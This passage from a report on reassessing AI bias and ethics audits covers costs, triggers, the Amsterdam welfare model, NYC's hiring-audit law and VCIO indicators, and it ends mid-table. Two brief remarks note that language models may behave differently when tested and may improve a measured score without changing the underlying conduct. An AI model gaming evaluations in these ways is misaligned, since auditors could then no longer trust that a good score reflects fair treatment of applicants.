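This scheme would stop companies from using a certificate long after the facts behind it had changed. Its weak point is the definition of a material change, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on one for AI. Certificates will lapse constantly if the definition is too broad, but will remain valid after changes that matter if it is too narrow.

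A certificate can also lapse when the system hasn't changed. Under *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), authorities could suspend or revoke a certificate if a serious incident occurs, the evidence is found to be wrong or incomplete, or regulators change a threshold. Suppose the ranking tool has an impact ratio of 0.82. If a regulator raises the minimum from 0.80 to 0.85, that measurement no longer justifies the certificate, even though it is still accurate.

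*R-BED* (2026) offers a way to avoid repeating the whole assessment. The organisation keeps a register that links each piece of evidence to the parts of the system it depends on, with a review date and a list of events that could invalidate it. After a change to the system, the organisation may only need to record the change, ask a person to confirm that the evidence still holds, or repeat a test. For example, if the provider changed the ranking tool's scoring model, the employer would have to repeat the paired test, but its evidence on whether rejected applicants receive an explanation might still be valid.

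Triggers work only if someone notices the event. In Facchini's study, provider announcements could have prompted new audits for the three models that disappeared, but not for GPT-4.1, whose answers changed under the same name without notice. Logging the model version can reveal some changes, but Claude Fable 5.1 changed while its reported version stayed the same. To cover this gap, the employer can run a small fixed test every month and treat a clear shift in the results as a trigger for a fuller assessment.

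### What assessments have cost

*Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* gives the most detailed account of how much work an ethics audit takes. It follows an audit of the drug company AstraZeneca in the last quarter of 2021. Outside auditors reviewed how the company governed AI and looked closely at selected projects. The audit took 14 weeks and around 2,000 person-hours, or about three and a half people working full-time. It was relatively light, with no technical tests of individual models.

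That figure excludes the preparation. AstraZeneca spent more than six months writing its ethics principles and another year introducing them across the company. About four full-time staff coordinated this work during 2020 and 2021. The company funded the doctoral research of one of the study's authors, so the study's positive conclusions call for more caution than its figure for hours.

The length of the audit matters as well as its cost. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, about 13 weeks later. A company that began a 14-week audit of a replacement on the day of the announcement would finish after the shutdown.

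While the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, the European Commission estimated that certifying one system would cost €16,800 to €23,000 on average, or about 10–14% of its development cost, according to the AstraZeneca study. This implies a development cost of roughly €165,000. Independent researchers supported the estimate, while critics considered it too low. It is much lower than the AstraZeneca figure, but the two are compatible because certifying one system is a smaller task than reviewing a large company's governance.

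Smaller projects need fewer hours, but some of those hours recur. In *What Is the Cost of AI Ethics?*, Kemell and Vakkuri (2024) divide the costs into an initial investment and later maintenance, and record the ethics work in three small software projects. In one, a four-person team was building a prediction tool for education. A 1.5-hour training workshop with 13 people and a 2.5-hour kick-off meeting with five took 32 person-hours in total. After that, an ethics expert met one to four of the developers for an hour a week, which added 2 to 5 person-hours a week. After 7 to 16 weeks, these meetings would have taken at least as much time as the workshop and kick-off.

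This is a minimum, because nobody recorded how long the developers spent using the ethics method itself. The researchers had collected the data to develop that method, not to measure costs. They also saw that recurring work can be vulnerable to cuts. Another of the projects cut its ethics activities to save resources as it neared completion, even though the customer had specifically asked for ethical software.

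Fees for bias audits are hard to compare with these figures. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) warns that some Japanese companies might give up recruitment AI rather than pay for a full external audit, but gives no amounts. It also predicts that auditors will refuse work if their fees do not reflect the risk that a rejected applicant will sue them. The price of an audit may therefore depend on legal liability as well as the hours worked.

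Software can do part of this work. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes a program that their company, Eticas, built to automate the bias tests New York City requires. They still had problems with data reliability and with how the tests covered different groups.

Running a test on a language model can be very cheap. Facchini's prompt is about 140 words long, or roughly 200 tokens, the units providers charge by. With short answers, a run of 5,400 calls uses just over 1.1 million tokens. At an assumed price of €10 per million tokens, one run costs about €12 and the entire study about €530. Models that write out their reasoning first would cost more. These figures exclude the much larger cost of designing the test and analysing the answers.

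With monitoring, by contrast, most of the work comes before the first result. Some of Brecker and colleagues' interviewees said that tools for rechecking systems after updates were so expensive that they made certain uses of AI uneconomic. People also had to set up the tools in advance and operate them. Prices have probably changed since 2022, but an employer without good logs still has to create them.

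### An annual cost model

These figures cover different tasks, so they cannot directly show which method is cheapest for the ranking tool. A simple model can show what the answer depends on:

annual cost = fixed cost + cost per round × number of rounds

A round is one reassessment, whether a date or a trigger prompts it. The model includes only person-hours because computing costs are small. Every number in the next table is an assumption except the number of reviewers, 15, which comes from the Z-Inspection example.

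| | Fixed hours per year | Hours per round | What the hours cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | 60 | 600 | Keeping the team and records ready; 15 people for 40 hours each |
| Benchmark | 300 | 20 | Writing and refreshing 500 pairs of applications; running the test and analysing the results |
| Monitoring | 700 | 5 | Maintaining the logs and software and reading the regular results; checking the system again after a change |

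The model gives these totals:

| Rounds | Expert review | Benchmark | Monitoring | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One every three years | 260 hours a year | 307 | 702 | Expert review |
| 1 a year | 660 | 320 | 705 | Benchmark |
| 4 a year | 2,460 | 380 | 720 | Benchmark |
| 12 a year | 7,260 | 540 | 760 | Benchmark |
| 52 a year | 31,260 | 1,340 | 960 | Monitoring |

The ranking changes at three points. Expert review is cheapest if the employer needs less than one round every 29 months or so, and becomes the most expensive at slightly more than one round a year. Monitoring becomes cheaper than the benchmark at 27 rounds a year, more than most employers are likely to need unless the tool changes every couple of weeks.

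The most important assumption is that every expert review starts from the beginning. Suppose that after a limited change, each of the 15 reviewers needs only 10 hours instead of 40. A round then takes 150 hours. At one round a year, expert review takes 210 hours in total, the fewest of any method, and it still takes fewer hours than monitoring at up to four rounds. A register like the one in *R-BED* could make such partial reviews possible by showing which findings a change affects. The people Brecker and colleagues interviewed doubt that this works for systems that keep learning, because a single change can affect the whole system.

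With the plain monthly threshold in the earlier example, a fair tool would trigger about 1.8 false alarms a year. Assuming each takes 40 hours to investigate, they would add 72 hours a year to monitoring, and the benchmark would then take less time than monitoring for up to 31 rounds.

At an assumed rate of €80 an hour, one full expert review a year would cost €52,800, more than twice the Commission's highest figure for certification. Z-Inspection's reviewers work unpaid, which lowers the price for the system's owner but doesn't necessarily reduce the hours required. Few volunteers could give 40 hours every month.

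The methods find different problems, so the one that takes the fewest hours is not always the best choice. The paired test of names, for example, would never reveal how the tool treats carers. An employer could combine the methods, with one full expert review a year and a benchmark after each of 12 changes, which would take 1,200 hours. Adding two partial reviews, for changes where the benchmark gave a worrying result, would bring the total to 1,500 hours, compared with 7,260 for twelve full reviews.

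Even 1,500 hours may be too much for a small employer or a low-risk tool. *Ethics as a Service* argues that self-updating systems need continuous audits, but that oversight should be proportionate to the risk. A tool that only sorts applications by date does not need the same programme as one that decides who gets an interview. Employers using the same ranking tool could also share the cost of a benchmark, although each would still have to examine how its own recruiters use the results.

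### Automating the evaluation

If human reviews cost too much to repeat, one response is to automate them. Brusseau and Craveiro argued in *Why automatic AI ethics evaluations are coming, and how they will work* (2022) that an AI ethics audit can take too much time and money to be practical. They proposed having software do much of the work, using language processing and machine learning, and described a project at Pace University in New York and the University of Trento in Italy. The evaluations would help investors as well as companies that have to meet legal requirements.

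Under the cost model, automation would have to cut an expert review to at most 165 hours per round, a reduction of about 70%, to match monitoring at four rounds a year. At 12 rounds, the limit would be about 58 hours, a reduction of about 90%, which would leave each of the 15 reviewers less than four hours per round. In practice, the savings would have to be larger, because someone has to build the software and check its findings.

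Software could do parts of a review, such as comparing a new version of a provider's documents with the old one, looking for claims without evidence, or drafting answers to standard questions. In the Seoul project, AI drafts needed substantial revision but also raised points that the human experts had missed. This supports using software to prepare a review and having people decide what the findings mean.

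Software that reads documents is less useful for problems that nobody has written down, such as the ranking tool's treatment of carers. An AI system might suggest asking about gaps in work histories, but someone would still have to visit the workplace or obtain the records to answer the question.

Talat (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, criticises language-processing methods that try to predict what is moral, and calls for work centred on transparency, democratic values and accountability. This criticism applies more to a program that gives a company an ethics score than to one that finds relevant passages. A scoring program has to weigh values such as privacy and fairness against each other, and the people affected may have no way to question how it did so.

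An automated evaluator can also drift. If it relies on a provider's language model, that model may change between the March and September evaluations, as GPT-4.1 did between Facchini's first two rounds. The employer would therefore need calibration cases for the evaluator, as it would for a new human panel.

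## Do assessments predict and prevent harm?

A recent, affordable assessment on which all the assessors agree can still fail to prevent harm. The system may treat people differently in real decisions than it did in the assessment, or its owner may read the findings and change nothing. Rismani and colleagues found no measure that researchers had traced all the way to harm, so the best evidence comes from a few cases in which someone later compared an assessment with what happened.

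### Smart Check before its pilot

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can send the application to the city's investigators, who may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. By the city's figures, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a machine learning model that would take over the first screening. Officials wanted it to send fewer people to the investigators and find a larger share of faulty applications. They projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

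The newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project together. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the analysis. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals (Lighthouse Reports, *The Limits of Ethical AI*). The journalists so had to trust the city, and some reruns did not exactly reproduce its earlier numbers.

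Smart Check was trained on 3,400 past investigations and used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age. The model's public entry in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists the city's assessments of data protection, human rights, AI risks and information security. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

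In the autumn of 2021, the city presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 members, including welfare recipients and their advocates. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data in this way was disproportionate. It also objected to variables such as year of birth. The city removed age and some other variables but continued with the project.

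### The bias tests

To test the model for bias, the city had to decide which errors to count. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Everyone the model flags, as a share of the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | People it wrongly flags, as a share of the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
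| False positive rate | People it wrongly flags, as a share of those who need no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the last because flags against them were more likely to be wrong. The city chose the false positive share to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

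On this measure, the original model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones (17.68/13.70 = 1.29). It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women.

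The data scientists corrected the model by reweighting its training data. Among past cases that deserved investigation, they gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one. Among cases that did not deserve investigation, they did the reverse. This weakened the link the model had learned between a migration background and a faulty application. The gap between nationalities in wrongful flags almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

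The correction also widened the gap in the false discovery rate and increased the disadvantage that full-time parents already faced relative to other applicants. City officials did not know about the effect on parents because their bias analysis did not include whether applicants had children.

### The live pilot

Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023, and people it flagged could now face an investigation. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The table shows which group each process was more likely to flag wrongly.

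| | Caseworkers | Original model | After reweighting | Live pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | About equal | Dutch |
| Gender | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |

The model also flagged more people than the city had intended, and was no better than a caseworker at finding applications that warranted investigation. Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess partly to the training data, in which more than half of the cases were labelled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population.

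This difference can also distort a bias test, because the city's chosen measure depends on the mix of applicants:

false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − share who need investigation)

The figures for the original model imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others in that dataset needed investigation. If only 7% of each group needed it among real applicants, and the model's error rates stayed the same, the model would wrongly flag 24% of Dutch applicants and 41% of the others. Non-Dutch applicants would then be 70% more likely to be wrongly flagged, compared with 29% in the test. Nearly nine in ten flags against Dutch applicants would be wrong, compared with four in ten in the test.

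This calculation helps explain why the pilot produced too many flags, but not why the bias changed direction. The change may be partly due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 12.2% of the women and 10% of the men, a relative difference of 22%. That gap of 2.2 percentage points would have a margin of error of about three points either way. If wrongful flags were much more common, the same relative difference would be harder to attribute to chance.

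The city's own account is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts of bias are compatible, since a gap can appear in the data without being large enough to prove discrimination. The accounts of performance conflict, and the city's claim is hard to check because, as Lighthouse Reports notes, the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so there was no direct comparison.

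### What each assessment of Smart Check found

| Assessment | Problems found | Problems missed |
|---|---|---|
| Participation Council | Variables that could discriminate, intrusion on privacy, little benefit for the intrusion | Which groups the model would treat worse |
| Official and consultants' reviews | None serious enough to withhold approval | The failures in the pilot |
| Bias test of the original model | Bias against migrants and men, and the caseworkers' own bias | Bias against parents |
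| Bias test after reweighting | Remaining bias against men | The reversal in the pilot |
| Live pilot | Too many flags, and signs of bias against women and Dutch applicants | Whether the model was discriminating or the gaps arose by chance |

The council came closest to predicting the outcome, but this is weak evidence that such bodies predict well. A group that opposes every system of this kind will be right whenever one fails, and the project's manager doubted that the council would ever have approved Smart Check. The council's concerns about privacy and proportionality would also have remained valid if the pilot had gone well.

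Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned more specifically that reweighting could reduce bias against migrants as a whole while leaving, for example, migrant women worse off. The published group comparisons treat nationality and gender separately, so they cannot confirm or refute this.

The tests gave more precise results than the council or de Zwart did, and the first one led directly to a correction. But the second also gave the city confidence to proceed. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said of the reweighted model, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process." The public register contained a similar claim, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics. That claim was still in the entry at its last edit in September 2025, almost two years after the pilot failed.

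In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not rule out discrimination. Team members had wanted another 12 months to refine the model. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The decision protected later applicants from the model's errors, but caseworkers still assessed them, and the city had found in its own analysis that caseworkers were biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times. Monitoring the pilot therefore prevented further harm from the model, but only after applicants had been exposed to its errors, and caseworkers' bias may still harm others.

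### A health score that predicted the wrong thing

Amsterdam's tests at least counted wrongful investigations, the harm officials feared. The health software that Jacobs and Wallach use as an example shows what happens when a test measures something else. It treated patients' costs as a sign of their needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied it in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large US hospital.

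The software gave each patient a risk score, and the hospital automatically considered those above the 97th percentile for a programme of extra care. The score predicted costs well for both Black and white patients, and those with the same score went on to have similar costs. But it failed as a guide to need, since Black patients at the 97th percentile had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

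Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They found the disparity because they could compare the score with an independent measure of health.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, the Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than the white patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer trained the software to predict a combination of health and cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. In October 2019, New York State regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the software, and asked the company to show that the software did not discriminate or to stop using it.

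The audit produced a diagnosis, a working correction and pressure from regulators. But the 84% figure measures how a new score performed on old records. To show that the correction prevented harm, someone would have to compare the care that Black patients received before and after hospitals adopted it.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

The Amsterdam and Optum cases each concern a single system, while New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers automated hiring and promotion tools across the city. Employers may use such a tool only if it has had an independent bias audit within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates, as *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) explains. Penalties start at $500 for a first violation.

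*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) lists what an audit must calculate, including selection or scoring rates and the impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations of the two. An audit that meets only this minimum would not detect screening by age, which the EEOC alleged against iTutorGroup. The city's rules also do not specify whether the auditor examines the tool alone or the whole decision process. An audit of only the ranking tool's scores could miss recruiters who pass over highly ranked women.

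Many tools give scores instead of decisions. For these, the rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this comparison cannot reliably detect bias, because it ignores differences elsewhere in the distribution. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the two shares is 1.00, which indicates no disparity. But if the 20 highest scores all belong to men and the recruiters interview only the top 20, no woman gets an interview.

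According to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), the law also requires no action when an audit finds a disparity, and employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. The law firm Fisher Phillips notes that employers can avoid coverage by making sure that managers, not the tool, play the predominant role in decisions. Giving recruiters real control might reduce an employer's reliance on a faulty tool, but an employer that only described its process differently would avoid the audit without helping any applicant.

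Employers published only 19 audits linked to the law in its first six months. Researchers also searched employers' websites for the required audits and notices to candidates. Consumer Reports' *New Research* reports that 14 of 267 employers had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. The published study, *Null Compliance* (2024), extended the search to 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick et al., 2025) found 116 public audits up to early November 2024, which were very hard to locate and archive.

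None of these figures gives a compliance rate, because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer without a posted audit is breaking the law, does not use such a tool, or has decided that the law does not apply.

Published audits may also be unusually favourable. Most of those in the website search met the four-fifths threshold, although other research suggested that many hiring tools do not. The researchers suspected that employers withheld bad results. A published audit that reveals discrimination can become evidence in a lawsuit, so a company's lawyers may consider it safer not to publish. If so, the law most strongly discourages employers from publishing audits that reveal discrimination, which are the ones applicants most need to see.

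Official enforcement did little to counter this incentive. The New York State Comptroller audited how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's team found 17 potential ones. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", citing inaccurate compliance reviews and problems handling complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city promised improvements, according to the title of DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

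By November 2026 the agency had a more assertive commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) warned companies to expect more aggressive enforcement. The warning covers the agency's work in general, including consumer protection, so it is only indirect evidence of stricter enforcement against employers that use hiring tools.

Even full compliance would not show that the law had reduced discrimination, because counts of published documents don't measure who got interviews. To show a reduction, researchers would have to compare what happened to applicants before and after an audit, or at employers the law covers and similar employers elsewhere.

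### How reviews, scores and monitoring lose their effect

Expert reviews depend on the cooperation of the system's owners. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that Z-Inspection relies on owners to request the assessment, supply the relevant information and carry out the recommendations, and that owners may have reasons not to. For example, the employer with the ranking tool could give a review team its fairness policy but leave out the interview log. The team would then write a careful report on a process that the employer mostly doesn't follow. According to Vetter and colleagues, how to motivate owners to act on advice is still an open research question.

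Owners can also follow only the advice that is convenient. Amsterdam accepted the Participation Council's objections to particular variables but rejected its main recommendation, which was to abandon the whole experiment. Counting adopted recommendations would make this look like a partial success, so such counts are a poor measure of influence unless they also show which recommendations mattered most.

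A developer can improve a score without improving the conduct it is meant to measure. Botelho and Wang (2026) found that language models avoided ranking women founders last but did not make them more likely to win. Suppose a model ranks two men first and third and two women second and fourth. The men's average rank is 2 and the women's is 3. If the model swaps the bottom two, both averages become 2.5. A test of average rank would then show no gap, but a man still wins, so the women gain nothing if only the winner gets funding.

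This pattern could arise because developers trained the models to pass a particular test, or because the models generally avoid answers that look hostile to women. Either way, an auditor who measures only the average, or only how often women come last, would be too optimistic.

Unfair treatment can also move to a stage that nobody is measuring. Facchini cites a study of ride-sharing by Mejia and Parker (2021). Earlier work had documented discrimination in drivers' decisions to accept rides. After the platforms changed what drivers could see about a request, Mejia and Parker no longer found discrimination at that stage, but they did find it in cancellations after acceptance. An indicator based on acceptances would have missed it. Models may also behave differently when they are being tested.

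Continuous monitoring is harder to satisfy with a one-off improvement, but whoever receives the alert must be able to act on it. Facchini points out that monitoring proposals usually assume the organisation watching the system can also change it. An employer that buys access to a language model cannot retrain the model, although it can suspend its own tool or complain. In Amsterdam, the city government ran the model, received the results and could end the pilot, which made it much easier to act on a bad result.

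### Where assessments changed conduct

Assessments have changed developers' conduct where the assessors, or people who read their findings, controlled something the developers wanted. At Stanford University, the Ethics and Society Review controls the release of certain research grants. Researchers who win them must describe the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce those risks. A panel from several fields comments on the plan and may ask for changes, and the university releases the funds only after the process is complete.

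*Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) reports on the first year, when the panel reviewed 41 proposals. In a survey, 58% of the researchers who responded said the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. These are self-reports, and researchers may exaggerate the influence of a review that their funding depends on. The projects were also at an early stage, when designs are easy to change. The result is stronger evidence for review before development than for review of a product that customers already use.

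Large improvements have also followed public scores. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published the error rates of three companies' software for classifying gender from photographs. On pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from African and European countries, the software made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies that the first audit had not named. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

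| Company | In the first audit? | First test, 2017 | Second test, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

The comparison suggests that public naming made a difference, since Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the first audit, did worse in the second than the companies it had named. But this was not a controlled experiment, because the companies differed in other ways, and without earlier scores for Amazon and Kairos, nobody can tell how much they had improved on their own. The second audit also used the same photographs, so the named companies could have tuned their software to similar pictures. More accurate software can still harm people, for example if a government uses it to monitor a minority. The audit addressed unequal errors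 and did not consider whether anyone should classify faces this way.

An outside review can also lead an organisation to stop using a system. The Dutch municipality of Nissewaard used an algorithm from the company Totta Data Lab to look for welfare fraud. The research organisation TNO examined the algorithm and found that it gave different results for the same input. TNO also concluded that it was difficult to check whether the company had met the transparency requirements. According to a parliamentary paper, Tweede Kamer (2021), these conclusions led the municipality to stop using the algorithm. TNO could reach the first finding without defining fairness. If the same input can produce two different results, at least one of them is wrong, and the municipality could not know how many residents it had investigated because of such an error.

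## What a measurable indicator of ethical risk requires

Before an employer can act on an impact ratio, someone has to decide which harm it indicates, how low it may fall, and who must respond if it falls below that limit. One method for making these decisions starts from an abstract value, such as fairness, and works down to something an assessor can observe.

### From values to observables

The method is called VCIO, after its four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables. A research group proposed it in 2020, and the German technology association VDE published a revised version as a standard, which Hauschke and Hildebrandt (2022), in *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, set out. The levels work as follows:

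- a value is a general concern, such as transparency;
- a criterion defines what fulfils or violates the value, such as documentation of the data sets;
- an indicator is a question that helps to check the criterion, such as whether the developers documented where the data came from;
- an observable is one of the possible answers, graded from A to G. For the question about data, an A requires structured records of how the developers handled the data, who collected it and by what method, while a G means that there are no records.

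The grades are modelled on the energy labels on household appliances (VDE, 2022). Hallensleben, who led the project, says in a presentation that a product might get an A for privacy and a D for transparency. He contrasts such labels with explicit moral rules and with ethics boards that settle only the procedure for making decisions.

The lower levels do not follow logically from the higher ones. Hauschke and Hildebrandt stress that each level requires new value judgements, so two teams that both start from fairness may end up asking different questions. VCIO makes these judgements visible and therefore easier to dispute, but it does not justify them. The standard also leaves companies, users and governments to set minimum grades.

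### A robot that looks for radiation

In *Implementing AI Ethics* (2025), Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand add principles between values and criteria and call the result VPCIO. They define a value as a desirable state and a principle as a guide to action. They add principles because a developer cannot work out what to do from a value alone, and because most ethics guidelines consist of principles. Their version has only three values: well-being, justice and understanding. Transparency, privacy, accountability and reliability, which are values in the 2022 standard, become principles.

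Their main case study is a robot that enters an area ahead of the emergency crew when the area may contain a radioactive source. An operator steers the robot, and AI helps detect hazard symbols and people. The table shows the steps from the value of well-being to a single question.

| Level | Content for the robot |
|---|---|
| Value | Well-being |
| General principle | Beneficence (doing good) |
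| Specific principle | Enhancing autonomy |
| Criterion | Enhancing human decision-making |
| Indicator | "Does the system encourage the user to make decisions?" |
| Observable | An answer graded from A to G |

To earn an A, the robot must give the operator all relevant information and must not push any of the options it suggests. The operator must also be able to choose a different option just as easily. These criteria are much more specific than "well-being", but assessors could still disagree about whether a robot meets them. If the display showed the shortest route in green, one assessor might see useful information and another might see pressure.

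The assessor then combines the grades upwards, from indicators to criteria, principles and values. Some indicators are "negative anchors", necessary conditions. If one fails, good grades elsewhere cannot offset it. In an invented example from Martin and colleagues, a robot needs at least a C for protection against attacks but gets a D, so the criterion fails. Someone has to choose a rule for how far that failure carries. The robot's overall grade for well-being is a B if the failure stops at the criterion, and a D if it carries through to the top.

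Martin and colleagues argue that this choice should depend on the use. They imagine that the robot detects 95% of people in the danger zone but only 50% of people of colour. They consider such a robot unacceptable, so the failure should carry through to the value of justice. For a photo face-swapping app that works less well when one face is white and the other is not, they accept that someone might reasonably limit the failure's effect to the criterion.

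Both cases are thought experiments. They show that the method can reflect differences in context, but they don't show that two assessors would give the same grades or that a good grade predicts less harm.

### What an indicator needs

Many VCIO questions concern documents and procedures, but monitoring requires a quantitative indicator that someone can measure on a system in use. Such an indicator has to meet nine requirements.

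An indicator of ethical risk should name a harm and the people who would suffer it. If an employer reported only a "fairness score" of 85, nobody could tell whether women, older applicants or carers were losing interviews. An improvement for one group could also hide a loss for another. In Amsterdam, reweighting reduced the welfare model's bias against migrants but disadvantaged parents more, and the city's test did not cover parents.

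An indicator also needs a stated standard and the names of those who chose it. Otherwise, people may mistake one group's preference for a neutral fact. Of the 17 experts in the project group for VDE's 2022 standard, nine worked for BASF, Siemens or SAP. VDE's rules do not require every affected group to take part. A job seeker might have asked different questions, though this does not make the standard wrong.

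A standard borrowed from someone else can also be withdrawn. The Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, may soon be rescinded. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent its proposal to rescind them to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC says that rescinding the guidelines would not affect how other agencies apply them. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) adds that employers would still be liable for unequal outcomes. An employer that used 0.80 only because it was in the guidelines would need another justification for it.

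The third requirement is data that the employer can lawfully obtain, including data on group membership, because the indicator cannot be calculated without it. Such data can also become scarcer. *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race and sex* (Hsu, 2026) describes the EEOC's 2–1 vote in December 2026 to stop collecting figures on workers' race and sex, which companies had been required to report since 1966. Those reports covered employees, not applicants, but a company that no longer has to count its employees by race and sex may see less reason to count its applicants that way.

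A baseline shows what the number would be without the tool. Suppose the impact ratio with the tool is 0.85. The tool may have helped women if recruiters working alone had a ratio of 0.75, but it may have harmed them if that ratio was 1.00. Without a baseline, an employer could withdraw a tool that was fairer than the recruiters it replaced.

Managers also need to know the indicator's measurement error, or they will react to chance variation, and they need to know how sensitive it is to real change. A VCIO grade for documentation would stay the same if the tool began to rank women lower, because the documents would not have changed. The impact ratio, by contrast, can change when nothing relevant has, as when extra vacancies raised it from 0.70 to 0.80. The employer can test sensitivity by moving some women down an old ranked list and checking whether the indicator falls by the expected amount.

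Finally, the indicator needs a justified threshold, an owner and a response due by a certain date. If the threshold has no justification, a manager can change it after a bad result. If there is no owner, the recruiters and the provider may each assume that the other is dealing with the alert. If no response is required, the owner can acknowledge the alert every month without changing anything.

### Setting a threshold

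A threshold should reflect the consequences of acting too early and too late. Let p be the probability, given the data, that the tool really disadvantages women. Let H be the harm of ignoring a real problem and A the harm of responding to a problem that does not exist. The response is worthwhile when:

p × H > (1 − p) × A, or equivalently p > A / (A + H)

If the people setting the threshold think that ignoring a real problem is nine times as bad as reading a sample of applications needlessly, they should order the reading once p, the probability of a real problem, exceeds 1/10. If they think that suspending the tool needlessly is as bad as missing a real problem, they should suspend it only when p exceeds 1/2. An indicator can therefore need two thresholds, one for a minor response and one for a drastic response.

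The formula does not supply H or A. Comparing a lost interview with an hour of a recruiter's time is an ethical judgement, so people who could lose the interview should have a say in it. Estimating p also requires an assumption about how common such problems are in similar tools. Perhaps some wrongs should not be weighed this way at all. A negative anchor suits those better, because it treats a single failure as decisive whatever the benefits elsewhere.

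### Decisional value scores

Some researchers have looked for one metric that would fit many values and many kinds of system. Waters, Mapp and Honenberger (2024), in *Decisional value scores*, propose to score each decision against an ethical standard and then combine the results. The average score is:

average score = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_N) / N

N is the number of decisions, and each a is the degree, from 0 to 1, to which a decision meets the standard. If a can only be 0 or 1, the result is the share of decisions that meet the standard. The researchers also define a score for a single decision and a total for all decisions, so the measures cover the scale of a system's effects as well as its typical conduct.

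In the ranking tool's first hiring round, the employer rejected 744 of 900 applicants. Suppose 558 of them received an accurate explanation. The transparency score is then 558/744 = 0.75. But if the employer also counts the 156 interview invitations as decisions, and treats them as needing no explanation, the score rises to 714/900 = 0.79. Waters and colleagues acknowledge that there are several ways to count a system's decisions, and that comparisons make sense only if everyone counts the same way.

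They tried the approach on the transparency of three language models that were current in 2024. They rated each model on how much its developer had published, how well people could explain its outputs and how freely they could experiment with it:

| Model | Accessibility | Explainability | Explorability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
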